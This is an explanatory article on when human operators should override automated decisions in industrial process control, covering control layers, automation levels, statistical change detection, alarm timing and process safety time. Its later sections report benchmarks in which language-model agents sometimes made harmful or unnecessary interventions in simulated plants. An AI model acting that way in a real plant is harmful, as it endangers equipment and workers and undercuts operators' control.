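# When human operators should override fast automated decisions in industrial control

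## Who decides what in an industrial control system

An industrial control system is the equipment that measures and adjusts a physical process, such as a chemical reaction or the flow of power through a grid, to keep it near a chosen state. Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows. Controllers compare the readings with target values and operate valves, pumps and breakers to correct any difference. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) recounts that the first large continuous plants had one operator for each valve. This soon became impractical, and from the 1920s automatic controllers took over the routine work.

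Operators stayed in the control room to choose targets and to deal with whatever the controllers could not. Part of that job is overriding automated decisions. An automated decision is a machine's choice of control action, and an override is a human act that blocks, stops, replaces or reverses it. The machine may run on fixed logic, an optimiser or a model learned from data. A single plant unit usually has several such machines in layers, working at very different speeds, so it matters a great deal which one the operator overrides.

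Skogestad's lecture *Supervisory control* (2023) uses the example of a reactor whose contents give off heat as they react. Feed runs in, product runs out, and cooling water carries the heat away. The reactor is unstable because a hotter mixture reacts faster and releases more heat, so a small rise in temperature can keep growing. The plant can adjust the cooling flow. It must hold the temperature steady, and it sells the product for its composition.

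### The layers

The feedback loop is closest to the valve. A controller compares the measured temperature with its setpoint (the target value) and opens or closes the cooling valve to reduce the difference. Most are PID controllers, which respond to the present error, the error accumulated so far and the error's rate of change. They keep the reactor from drifting over seconds and minutes.

A second controller monitors composition. It changes the temperature setpoint, and the temperature loop then adjusts the valve. In the same way, the output of each higher layer is the setpoint of the layer below.

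In some plants model predictive control does this supervisory work. The controller holds a model of the process and, at each step, searches for the sequence of moves that minimises a cost of roughly this form:

$$J=\sum_{k=0}^{N}\left[(y_k-y_{s,k})^{T}Q\,(y_k-y_{s,k})+\Delta u_k^{T}R\,\Delta u_k\right]$$

Here $y_k$ is the predicted output $k$ steps ahead, $y_{s,k}$ is its setpoint, and $\Delta u_k$ is the change in the controller's inputs. The weights $Q$ and $R$ set the relative penalties for deviations from the setpoint and abrupt input changes. The controller applies only the first move of the best sequence, then takes new measurements and solves the problem again. On the reactor, it might raise the temperature target slowly because a quick rise would fully open the cooling valve and leave no spare cooling capacity.

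A setpoint optimiser, which engineers call real-time optimisation, may sit above that. It minimises the cost of feed and energy minus the value of the product, usually with a steady-state model of the plant. According to Skogestad's lecture, such optimisers are rarely used, predictive control is common in refining and petrochemicals but much less so elsewhere, and manual control is still widespread. On many reactors, then, the operator acts as the upper layer, and the only automated decisions to override are the loop's valve movements and the trips.

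The protective equipment is separate from all this. A protective relay cuts the power to the cooling pump's motor when it detects an electrical fault. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and valves. When the temperature crosses a limit, it brings the reactor to a safe state, for instance by stopping the feed. *Avoid utility disruptions in refinery operations* (Gould, 2025) gives the order in which a process plant should use its defences: the ordinary control system, then an alarm that prompts the operator to act, then the automatic trip, and finally the relief valve. The operator therefore acts after the control system and before the trip. The trip must finish within the process safety time, which is the interval between a failure and the accident it would cause.

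| Layer | What it decides at the reactor | Typical decision interval |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Whether to disconnect the pump motor | Tens of milliseconds |
| Safety instrumented system | Whether to stop the feed | About a second for the logic; longer for sensor and valve |
| Feedback loop | How far to open the cooling valve | Seconds or less |
| Model predictive control | Which temperature to aim for | Seconds to minutes |
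| Setpoint optimiser | Which composition and output to aim for | Minutes to hours, sometimes days |
| Operator | Responses to alarms, and any target no machine sets | Minutes to hours |

The intervals for predictive control and the setpoint optimiser vary widely with the plant. *A Three-Tier Time-Scale Architecture for Controlling Complex Nonlinear Systems* (2026) gives a few seconds to minutes for predictive control and a few minutes to a few hours for the optimising layer. *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) gives hours or a few days for economic decisions about setpoints.

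The gaps between the rows are deliberate. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that each layer should respond at least four times more slowly than the one below it, and preferably ten times. If the lower loop behaves as a first-order system with time constant $\tau_2$, it covers a fraction $1-e^{-t/\tau_2}$ of the distance to a new setpoint in time $t$. That is 63% after one time constant and 98% after four, when the layer above can safely treat the move as complete. The same minimum ratio follows from the characteristic equation of two nested first-order loops, $\tau_1\tau_2 s^2+\tau_1 s+1=0$, whose roots are real, so that the pair does not oscillate, only if $\tau_1/\tau_2\ge 4$. At a ratio of about three or less, the loops begin to interfere with each other.

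An operator who adjusts a setpoint acts as an outer loop and, like an automatic one, can cause swings by correcting before the inner loop has settled. If the temperature loop has a time constant of one minute and the operator changes the target every minute, each correction comes when the response to the last one is only 63% complete. The temperature will probably swing, even if each correction looked sensible at the time.

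### Where learned models sit

A learned model can have one of three roles in this structure. As an adviser, it predicts that the cooling pump will fail or recommends a temperature, and a person acts on the advice or ignores it. As a setpoint chooser, it replaces the optimiser or the predictive controller, while the ordinary loops still move the valves. As a direct controller, it moves the valves itself, as a reinforcement-learning controller has done on a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Japan.

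Official guidance favours using AI as an adviser. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with counterparts in six other countries, sorts example uses by plant level. Some local controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state. At higher levels, models look for early signs of equipment trouble, forecast maintenance and make recommendations to operators. Large language models belong mostly in the business network, and the agencies write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The examples include both established and potential uses, so they don't show how common each use is.

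The agencies distinguish passive systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which influence control directly. They urge caution with active systems because problems can escalate before an operator notices them. The setpoint chooser falls between the two. It doesn't move the cooling valve itself, but if it sets a bad temperature target, a correctly working control loop will adjust the valve to follow that target within seconds. The operator can conveniently intervene by rejecting the target and leaving the loop running.

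### Forms of override

Suppose the predictive controller has decided to raise the reactor's temperature target by five degrees, and the operator doubts the decision. The least disruptive response is to veto the change before it reaches the temperature loop, which is possible only if the controller waits. If the target is already rising, the operator can interrupt the change and hold the target at its current value. Once the target has reached its new value, the operator can reverse the change by restoring the old target. The temperature will return over several time constants, but the reversal won't change the product made in the meantime.

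Switching to manual is a larger intervention. If the operator takes over the composition target, the temperature loop still controls the reactor's temperature. If the operator also takes over the cooling valve, they must stabilise an unstable process by hand, second by second. CISA's advice that AI-enabled processes should be able to revert "to traditional automation or manual" covers both cases, but the first is usually much easier to manage. Shutdown stops the feed, but it also halts production and requires a restart. Gould describes a refinery where the loss of steam from one facility could set off a cascade of safety shutdowns in others, so a shutdown doesn't always make the whole site safer.

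The operator can also tighten the operating limits, the preset bounds within which the controller may act without approval. For example, the operator can set a ceiling two degrees above the present temperature and leave the controller in charge of everything below it. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) distinguishes trading control, where the person and the computer take turns being responsible for a task, from sharing it, where both work on the task at once. Unlike switching to manual, which trades control, tightening the limits is a form of sharing and spares the operator a handover in the middle of an upset.

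Control engineers also often use "override" to mean an automatic selector that takes over at a limit, which causes some confusion. *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints* (Skogestad, 2026) gives the example of an oil and gas well where the operator sets the opening of the feed valve. A pressure controller calculates the largest opening that keeps the well above 170 bar, and a selector passes on the smaller of the two values. The operator can always close the valve further, but the selector overrides any attempt to open it past the limit.

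### In the loop, on the loop, and the ten levels

A human in the loop must approve an action before it happens, while a human on the loop can stop an action that would otherwise go ahead. In practice, the two arrangements differ most when the operator does nothing, whether from distraction or doubt. If the system proposes raising a temperature target and the operator doesn't respond, the target rises only when the human is on the loop.

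Neither acting on an automated proposal without approval nor waiting for approval is always safe. If the proposal is to raise output, waiting costs a little money. If it is to increase cooling on a reactor that is heating up, waiting may be the worst option. CISA recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. This is practical for a target that changes every hour, but an operator could not approve each movement of a cooling valve.

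A finer scale exists. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, devised it for remotely operated underwater vehicles, and Sheridan later simplified it. In paraphrase, the ten levels are:

1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the possible actions.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It suggests a single action.
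5. It carries out that action if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to object, then acts. **This is the veto window.**
7. It acts without asking and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and its own program determines whether the person hears of it.
10. It selects and carries out every action, and takes no account of the person.

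Human in the loop corresponds to level 5, and human on the loop begins at level 6. Inagaki places the limit of final human authority at the same point. The operator keeps that authority up to level 5, while designs at level 6 and above break the principle that a person should always have the last word. The reactor's equipment covers a wide range of levels. A safety trip that stops the feed and sounds an alarm fits level 7. The temperature loop is nearer level 8, since it moves the valve all day and the operator learns of these movements by looking at the screen.

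A veto window is useful only if it gives the operator enough time to judge the decision. A system that allows thirty seconds to reject a new temperature target is at level 6 on paper, but if the operator needs two minutes to work out whether the target is wrong, it is effectively at level 7.

Inagaki reports a simulation in which Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki compared the middle levels of automation during an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator tube in a nuclear power plant. They modelled shutting off coolant flow in one pipe at levels 5, 6 and 7, and varied the reliability of both the operator and the automation. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, and level 7 the lowest mental workload. The operators were simulated as well as the plant, and the workload figures came from a theory of attention, so the result mainly shows that the best level depends on what one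 is trying to minimise.

A single level of automation for a whole system is also too coarse. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed choosing a level separately for acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The reactor's computer might collect and analyse data at a high level, work at only level 4 when choosing a new temperature, and implement the change without help. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher Kaber, agreed that such models may not describe how operators of complex systems behave. The levels are useful for stating what a design permits, but they are a poor basis for predicting how operators will use it.

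### Faster, more accurate, or open to improvement

People who argue about overrides tend to conflate three questions: whether the machine is faster than the operator, whether it is more accurate, and whether the operator can improve on its decision in the time left.

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed quick response to control signals among the things machines did better than people, and improvisation and judgement among the things people did better. But computing is often a small part of the delay in an automated response. In a worked example in PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), Gould estimated the response time of a high-temperature trip on a steam line. The sensor, in its protective metal sleeve, needed 5 to 40 seconds, the logic 0.5 to 1.5, the signal half a second, and the large shutdown valve 9 to 18, for a total of between 15 and 60 seconds. An operator watching that sensor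 would wait for the same reading, and a faster computer would save only about a second. A fast automated response can also be wrong. Gould studied the trip because it could shut the system down before the ordinary control system had had time to bring the temperature back.

Accuracy is how often the operator and the automation would each choose correctly, and general rankings of people and machines are little help in judging it. Inagaki cites Sheridan's objection that a list like Fitts's needs data specific to the context, which mostly do not exist, and adds that people lose their advantages when they are tired or short of time. Averages can also mislead in the automation's favor, because a predictive controller that beats the operator over a year of ordinary days may still be wrong when an unfamiliar feedstock arrives.

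Whether to override depends on the last question, and the answers to the other two do not settle it. Suppose the operator can judge the right cooling flow better than the controller but needs four minutes to do so, and the reactor will reach its trip limit in three. The operator's judgement will come too late to be useful. Now suppose an optimiser that is faster than the operator and usually more accurate has just raised the composition target, using readings from an analyser that the operator knows is out of calibration. The new target will take an hour to have its full effect and the operator can reject it in seconds, so there is time to override it.

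Operators can run short of attention as well as time. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's remark that a person with enough capacity to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no aid. On the reactor, an operator would most need to check the controller when the sounding alarms are also taking up their attention.

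## Why a faster automated decision is often a less certain one

Even when a reactor's temperature is steady, its sensor readings scatter around the true value. One high reading may mean that the cooling has begun to fail, or it may be noise. A controller that acts on the first high reading will be quick but often wrong. If it waits for more readings, it will be wrong less often, but the reactor may be heating up in the meantime. Engineers can use statistics to calculate fairly exactly how long the controller must wait. The time the controller then needs to work out its response is a separate delay with different remedies.

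### How many readings a decision needs

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for quality control in manufacturing. An inspector who uses it checks after each sample whether the evidence is strong enough to stop sampling, instead of fixing the number of samples in advance.

The test compares two hypotheses. On the reactor, they might be that the temperature is normal and that it has risen by a known amount. Each reading $x_i$ has a probability density $f_0(x_i)$ under the first hypothesis and $f_1(x_i)$ under the second. The logarithm of their ratio is positive if the reading favours a rise and negative if it favours normal running. The test adds these values up:

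$$S_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}$$

It stops and reports a rise when $S_n$ reaches an upper threshold $a$, stops and reports normal running when $S_n$ falls to $-b$, and otherwise takes another reading. The thresholds depend on the error rates the designer will accept. If $\alpha$ is the chance of reporting a rise that hasn't happened and $\beta$ the chance of missing a real one, then approximately

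$$a=\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha},\qquad b=\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the noise in each reading is independent and normally distributed, and a real rise equals one standard deviation of the noise. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th reading, measured in standard deviations above the normal temperature, it adds $x_i-\tfrac12$ to the sum. The average addition is +½ after a real rise and −½ without one, so the sum drifts unevenly towards the correct threshold.

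With error rates of 1%, both thresholds are $\ln 99\approx4.6$. After a real rise the sum finishes near +4.6 in 99% of cases and near −4.6 in the rest, so it has to travel about 4.5 on average, at half a unit per reading:

$$E[N]\approx\frac{(1-\beta)a-\beta b}{1/2}=\frac{0.98\times4.595}{0.5}\approx 9$$

A test with a fixed number of readings needs $(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2$ of them, where $z$ is the point on the normal curve that leaves the error rate in its tail. For 1% that is $(2.33+2.33)^2$, or about 22. With error rates of 0.1%, Wald's test needs about 14 readings on average and the fixed test about 38. (Wald's formula ignores the small overshoot when the sum crosses a threshold, so the true averages are about one reading higher.)

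Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore takes only about five more readings. The size of the rise matters far more. For a rise of $\delta$ standard deviations, each reading contributes $\delta^2/2$ on average, so a rise half as large takes four times as many readings, about 36 instead of 9.

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer readings on average when one of the two hypotheses is true. Their proof doesn't cover values between the two. If the temperature has risen by half the assumed amount, the sum has no drift and crosses a threshold only because of noise. That takes about 21 readings on average at the 1% thresholds and about 48 at the 0.1% thresholds, which is more than the fixed test would have used. Borderline cases take the longest, and a controller with a deadline will have to decide many of them on incomplete evidence.

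The time needed to collect a given number of readings depends on the sampling interval. A thermometer read once a second supplies nine readings in nine seconds, but a composition analyser that reports every five minutes takes 45 minutes.

### Watching for a change at an unknown time

Wald's test assumes that the same hypothesis has held since the first reading. A plant, however, may run normally for months before a pump fails, and a sum that had been falling all that time would take months to climb back. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple remedy, known as CUSUM (for cumulative sum), which never lets the sum fall below zero:

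$$W_n=\max\!\left(0,\;W_{n-1}+\ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\right)$$

The alarm sounds when $W_n$ reaches a threshold $h$. During normal operation the sum stays close to zero. After the fault it rises by an average of $D$ per reading, so detection takes about $h/D$ readings. For the one-standard-deviation shift, $D$ is ½.

Because the monitoring never ends, noise will eventually push the sum over any threshold. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that when the time of the change is fixed but unknown, the probability of a false alarm is not well defined, and the usual measure is the mean time to a false alarm during normal running. Setting $h=\ln\gamma$ guarantees a mean of at least $\gamma$ readings between false alarms. The detection delay is then about

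$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}.$$

At one reading a second, a detector set to allow one false alarm an hour can detect the one-standard-deviation shift in about 16 seconds. Allowing one false alarm a day raises the delay to about 23 seconds, one a month to about 30, and one a year to about 35. Going from one an hour to one a year makes false alarms nearly nine thousand times rarer and roughly doubles the delay. If the shift is half as large, detecting it at the one-a-year setting takes well over two minutes.

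A more sophisticated rule can't do much better. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, notes that no procedure gives the shortest expected delay for every possible time of change. Lorden therefore considered only procedures with a long enough mean time to a false alarm, and compared their worst-case expected delays. He showed that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this standard, which means that its disadvantage compared with any other of these procedures becomes negligible as false alarms become rarer. To get both fewer false alarms and faster detection, a plant has to improve its measurements. For example, halving the noise doubles the size of the shift, measured in standard deviations, and cuts the delay to about a quarter.

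*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives an example in which the alarm comes 60 samples after the change, and trying to detect the change sooner would have caused a false alarm at sample 112. The survey notes that 60 samples take two months at one sample a day, but one second at 60 samples a second. Whether such a delay matters depends on how far the process can move in that time and on the consequences of that movement.

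### Alarm delay timers

Many plants use a delay timer, a cruder rule that needs no probability model. It raises the alarm only after several consecutive readings over the limit. Its main purpose is to stop chattering, in which a signal close to its limit repeatedly sets off the same alarm. *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) lists chattering from noise and disturbance among the four main causes of alarm overload in control rooms.

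Take a sensor that gives one reading a second. During normal running, noise pushes 1% of readings over the limit. After a fault, 90% of readings are over it. An alarm that sounds on any single exceedance will give 36 false triggers an hour, and will detect a real fault in 1.1 seconds on average. If each reading is independent and exceeds the limit with probability $p$, the average wait for $n$ exceedances in a row is

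$$E[T_n]=\frac{1-p^n}{(1-p)\,p^n}\ \text{readings}.$$

Putting $p=0.01$ into this formula gives the time between false alarms, and $p=0.9$ gives the time to detect a fault.

| Consecutive exceedances required | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 2 | 2.8 hours | 2.3 seconds |
| 3 | 281 hours | 3.7 seconds |
| 4 | 3.2 years | 5.2 seconds |

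Requiring three consecutive readings above the alarm limit, instead of one, adds about 2.6 seconds and reduces false alarms from 36 an hour to one about every 280 hours. On most reactors that would be well worth the delay.

In practice, noise is seldom independent from one reading to the next. A gust of steam or a slow swing in the cooling water can push several consecutive readings over the limit. Suppose that noise still pushes 1% of readings over the limit, but that each false exceedance has a 50% chance of being followed by another. A new run of false exceedances then begins every 200 seconds on average, and a quarter of the runs reach three readings. The three-in-a-row rule therefore gives a false alarm about every 13 minutes, compared with every 280 hours if the noise were independent. Even a 10% chance of a repeat reduces the interval to about three hours.

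With the 50% repeat chance, the timer would have to require 14 exceedances in a row to get back to one false alarm in 280 hours, and it would take about 34 seconds to detect a fault. Sampling more often doesn't help much, because readings taken closer together are usually more alike. Wald's test and CUSUM have the same problem if their designer assumes the readings are independent. When neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.8 that fades steadily as readings get further apart, an average of ninety readings is only about as informative as an average of ten independent ones.

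A delay timer can also work on a combined signal. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a reactor and distillation column. Its monitor condensed many measurements into two statistics and confirmed a fault after three consecutive exceedances of either statistic's limit. In separate tests, it confirmed a failed pump, a loss of condenser cooling and a biased pressure sensor within two minutes. A vent valve that gradually lost capacity took 8.5 minutes, because the pressure had to move far enough to stand out from the noise.

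### Computing deadlines and stale data

Once the readings are in, the controller has to compute its response. A PID loop does this with a few multiplications, but a predictive controller has to solve an optimisation problem before its next move is due.

*Observer-Based Model Predictive Control for Isoflux Regulation in the EXL-50U Spherical Tokamak* (2026) gives timings for a controller that regulates the shape of the plasma in a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The controller works in about a millisecond. In simulations with measurement noise and a one-millisecond delay, the original program exceeded its time limit in 208 of 500 steps. After the researchers rewrote the implementation, it exceeded the limit in only 2, and the average computing time fell from 0.96 to 0.43 milliseconds. They changed only how the program carried out the calculation, so the faster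 version was no less accurate.

When faster code isn't enough, the designer can let the solver stop early. *Practical Considerations for Implementing Robust-to-Early Termination Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a method that runs until the available time is up and still returns a move that respects the process limits, though the move is suboptimal. On the reactor, the method might return a temperature path that is safe but wastes cooling water. If an ordinary solver is stopped early, its unfinished answer could break a limit.

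A slower decision also relies on older data. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes a slow model that chooses settings for a fast conventional controller. If the model takes a time $\tau$ to respond, the settings it issues at time $t$ are based on data from $t-\tau$, and they apply until its next response. With a response time of 30 seconds and no pause between calls, the data behind the current settings are 30 seconds old when the settings take effect and 60 seconds old when the next ones arrive. If the reactor were warming by a tenth of a degree a second, the settings would be based on a temperature three to six degrees too low.

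The fast controller limits the damage by reacting to new measurements in the meantime. According to the survey, the process stays within a band around its target if that controller can tolerate bounded disturbances and the language model's errors are bounded. The band widens as the errors grow and as the model is called less often.

Approvals can also become outdated. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) found that between 3.4% and 24.7% of correct approvals in five simulated software systems had become wrong eight simulation steps later.

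### How language-model agents perform

Several groups tested language models on process control in 2025 and 2026, mostly in the supervisory role an operator would otherwise fill. The models' decisions take seconds or minutes, long enough for conditions in many processes to change.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, used language models to set the power of two small laboratory heaters while a fan cooled one of them. A checking step rejected any proposal that would not bring the average temperature closer to the target, and the model then tried again. On the real heaters, a decision took 34 seconds on average and up to 73. In a simulation that paused while the model worked, the average was 12 seconds. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to stale data. The real heaters stayed on during each decision, so the temperatures no longer matched the readings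 the model was using, and it needed more attempts, which added to the delay. On the hardware, the tracking error with GPT-3.5 was about 35% larger than with an ordinary PID controller.

The *OperAItor* benchmark, by the same two researchers, is a better test of what extra deliberation achieves. It put agents through 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which end in a plant stop if no agent intervenes. An agent could start a standby pump, cut the feed or change a setpoint. The researchers varied how the system checked each proposed action before carrying it out. The table gives the results for the model GPT-5 nano, first when it could decide again every five minutes and then when only new events prompted a decision.

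| Check on each proposal | Repeated decisions: average time | Plant stops | Event-driven decisions: average time | Plant stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond valid format and range | 21 s | 9 | 8 s | 7 |
| Review by a second call to the model | 29 s | 11 | 20 s | 6 |
| Fixed rules on evidence and procedure | 42 s | 5 | 28 s | 5 |
| Fixed rules plus 30-minute simulation | 143 s | 6 | 99 s | 7 |
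| 30-minute simulation | 167 s | 5 | 118 s | 7 |

A scenario with a leaking drum shows how a slower decision can prevent a shutdown. With repeated decisions but no simulation check, the agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained the drum faster and caused a shutdown about 13 minutes after the leak began. Had the agent done nothing, the plant would have run for about 36 minutes. The agent with the simulation check reduced throughput instead and kept the plant running. Its decisions took nearly two and a half minutes longer on average, a delay that fit easily within the 36 minutes available.

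Overall, slower decisions were not reliably better. With event-driven decisions, the simulation check made GPT-5 nano almost fifteen times slower, but the number of stops stayed at seven. Another model, Mistral 7B, also had seven stops under every check, although its average decision time ranged from 66 to 405 seconds. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops are weak evidence.

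The benchmark paused the simulated plant while the agent was deciding. After the failure of the pump that returns liquid to the column, the plant shuts down in 6.9 minutes (414 seconds) if nobody intervenes. A decision that takes 405 seconds would leave about nine seconds to detect the failure and for the remedy to work. On a running plant, the slowest configurations would probably have failed to prevent some shutdowns that the benchmark counts as prevented.

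Across different models, a faster answer isn't necessarily a worse one. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models chose the same heating or cooling action as a set of expert rules. DeepSeek-V3 agreed in 98.5% of cases and took 6.3 seconds, while GPT-4o agreed in 93.1% and took 4.5. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task was both faster than GPT-4o and more often in agreement with the rules, at 3.8 seconds and 96.7%. The expert rules were right by definition because they were the standard of comparison, and a conventional program can apply them almost instantly. The experiment therefore shows what training can do for a small model but gives no reason to replace the rules.

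Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, found similarly mixed results for two models recovering simulated equipment from faults. On a unit that mixes liquids, GPT-4.1-mini recovered all 60 runs in an average of 33 seconds, while GPT-4o-mini recovered 51 in an average of 41 seconds. On a stirred-tank reactor, GPT-4.1-mini was more successful but slower, recovering 28 of 30 runs in an average of 52 seconds, while GPT-4o-mini recovered 23 in 43 seconds. A single call to either model took only two to three seconds. The rest of the time went to retrieving plant data, simulating the proposed actions and correcting rejected ones, so a faster model alone would save little time.

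Diagnosis improves with time for much the same reason as Wald's test does. Many faults look alike at first, and extra evidence helps distinguish them only if the decision-maker weighs it properly. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, put reasoning models in charge of the setpoints of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. The main model's first diagnosis was right in 10 of 39 runs, and its last was right in 26. It named a correct cause at some point in 33 runs, so in at least seven it dropped a correct diagnosis.

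Alhazmi also ran the same model at low and high reasoning effort, a nearly direct test of the effect of thinking time. In the only run where the two versions differed on whether the plant kept going, the low-effort version diagnosed a sticking valve and the plant tripped, while the high-effort version recognised a feed-composition problem and stabilised the plant. Across all 39 runs, the low-effort version's final diagnosis was right 27 times and the high-effort version's 26 times. Every action took effect after the same simulated three-minute delay, so answering faster gave no advantage.

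### When there is no trade-off

Waiting does very little harm if the process is slow. A process that behaves as a first-order system with a time constant of one hour completes less than 1% of its response to a disturbance in 30 seconds. With a time constant of one minute, it completes 39%. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives the time allowed for a decision from the process. Batch operations and slow supervisory tasks can tolerate tens of seconds per decision, but a language model is too slow for a process that needs a reaction within milliseconds. For an hourly change in the reactor's composition target, a controller could take dozens of extra temperature readings and run a simulation without any noticeable loss.

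In other cases waiting is useless because the error doesn't come from noise. If a predictive controller's model overstates the effect of the cooling valve, the controller will compute the wrong move, and more time will only give it a more exact solution based on the same wrong model. In one calculation in the heater experiment, the language model projected the temperature forward in a single step, when the equations call for many small ones. Its forecast was 0.09 degrees too high after three seconds and 3.3 degrees too high after thirty. More thermometer readings would not have corrected the calculation.

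Better forecasts don't prevent unnecessary interventions either. Alhazmi gave the models access to a simulator that had the plant's exact state and the disturbance acting on it. The models still intervened in 40 of 60 runs where the ordinary controllers would have handled the disturbance without help.

A biased sensor is worse, since more readings can make a wrong decision look better founded. If a thermometer has a constant bias $B$ and random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean squared error of an average of $n$ independent readings is

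$$B^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With a bias of two degrees and noise of one degree, the root-mean-square error is 2.24 degrees for one reading and still 2.00 for the average of a hundred. If the bias equals one standard deviation of the noise and the controller uses Wald's test with 0.1% error rates, the test will indicate a temperature rise in a normal reactor about 99.9% of the time, after about 14 readings.

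## How long a person needs to step in

An operator who knows that a thermometer reads two degrees high can correct a decision that more readings would not have fixed, provided there is enough time. The time available, called the process safety time, runs from a failure to the accident it would cause. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) quotes the definition in the 2004 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Under that definition, the failure can be in the process or in its ordinary control system, so a predictive controller that picks a dangerous temperature target has failed, just as a pump that stops has. The second edition of the standard, from 2016, keeps the term.

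### Dividing up the time

The operator can use only part of the process safety time. Some of it passes before the alarm sounds, and more passes after the operator has acted, while the valve moves and the process responds. In between, the operator needs time to notice the alarm, diagnose the fault, decide what to do and do it. This is the operator response time, and any time left over is margin.

Suppose the reactor normally runs at 80°C, the alarm limit is 86°C, and the vessel could rupture at 116°C. The temperature rises by half a degree a minute if a cooling line is partly blocked, and by three degrees a minute if the cooling pump fails. In both cases the remedy is to open a valve to a second cooling supply. The table gives the times in minutes.

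| Stage | Partly blocked line | Failed pump |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature rises to the alarm limit | 12 | 2 |
| Sensor lag and alarm delay | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Operator notices the alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Operator diagnoses the fault and decides | 10 | 10 |
| Operator acts | 5 | 5 |
| Valve moves | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Extra cooling stops the rise | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 34 | 24 |
| Process safety time | 72 | 12 |
| Margin | 38 | −12 |

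With the blocked line, the operator could take twice as long over the diagnosis and still have 28 minutes to spare. Even an operator who recognised the pump failure instantly would be two minutes late. An automatic trip that opens the same valve at 92°C would be in time, with two minutes to spare, because the temperature reaches 92°C after four minutes and the sensor, valve and cooling take six more.

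If a wrong automated decision had caused the slower rise, the takeover delay, from that decision until the operator took control, would have been 28.5 minutes. No alarm would have prompted the operator to look during the first 12.5 minutes.

Engineers don't all start the clock at the same point. Akintoye and Harrow estimate the process safety time from the alarm limit:

$$t=\frac{T_{\text{hazard}}-T_{\text{alarm}}}{dT/dt}$$

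For the failed pump this gives 30/3, or 10 minutes. The definition in IEC 61511 gives 12 minutes because it includes the rise to the alarm limit. Either figure is usable, but an engineer who compares a response time counted from the alarm with a limit counted from the failure will overestimate the margin.

The formula also needs a rate of change, and on an unstable reactor the temperature rise can accelerate. If the deviation from normal temperature grows exponentially with time constant $\tau$, it goes from 6 degrees at the alarm to 36 at the hazard in $\tau\ln 6$, or about $1.8\tau$. An engineer who assumes the rate at the alarm stays constant will get $5\tau$, nearly three times the actual time. Akintoye and Harrow therefore check their estimates with a dynamic simulation of the plant.

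Akintoye and Harrow applied the method to a distillation column that recovers xylene. In one simulated fault, a valve cut off the refrigerant to a condenser, and the gas leaving a compressor warmed from 62°C past its alarm at 80°C towards the design limit of 120°C. In another, a blocked outlet raised the column's pressure, and in a third, the liquid drained from its base. All three left operators far less time to respond than the 20 to 30 minutes that the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, recommends as a minimum for safety alarms. They concluded that an alarm could not count as effective protection against any of these faults.

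### The 30-minute convention in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators use a similar figure but apply it more formally. Under *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, safety systems should start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes, then keep the plant safe for about 30 minutes without help. Operators may still step in sooner to start a safety function or repair one that has failed, but not to cancel a correct safety action.

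ONR counts the time from when the plant alerts the operator, while WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, counts it from the initiating event, such as a burst pipe. ONR wants operators to have the full half hour to detect the problem, watch it develop, diagnose it and plan a response, and they can't start any of this until they have a sign of trouble. WENRA's starting point is probably easier to use in an accident analysis, which simulates the plant from the initiating event onwards.

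For many faults, it makes little difference whether the 30 minutes start at the event or at the alert, because the two come at nearly the same time. But if the alert comes ten minutes after the event, WENRA's rule leaves the operator 20 minutes to think, while ONR's requires the plant to manage without the operator until 40 minutes after the event.

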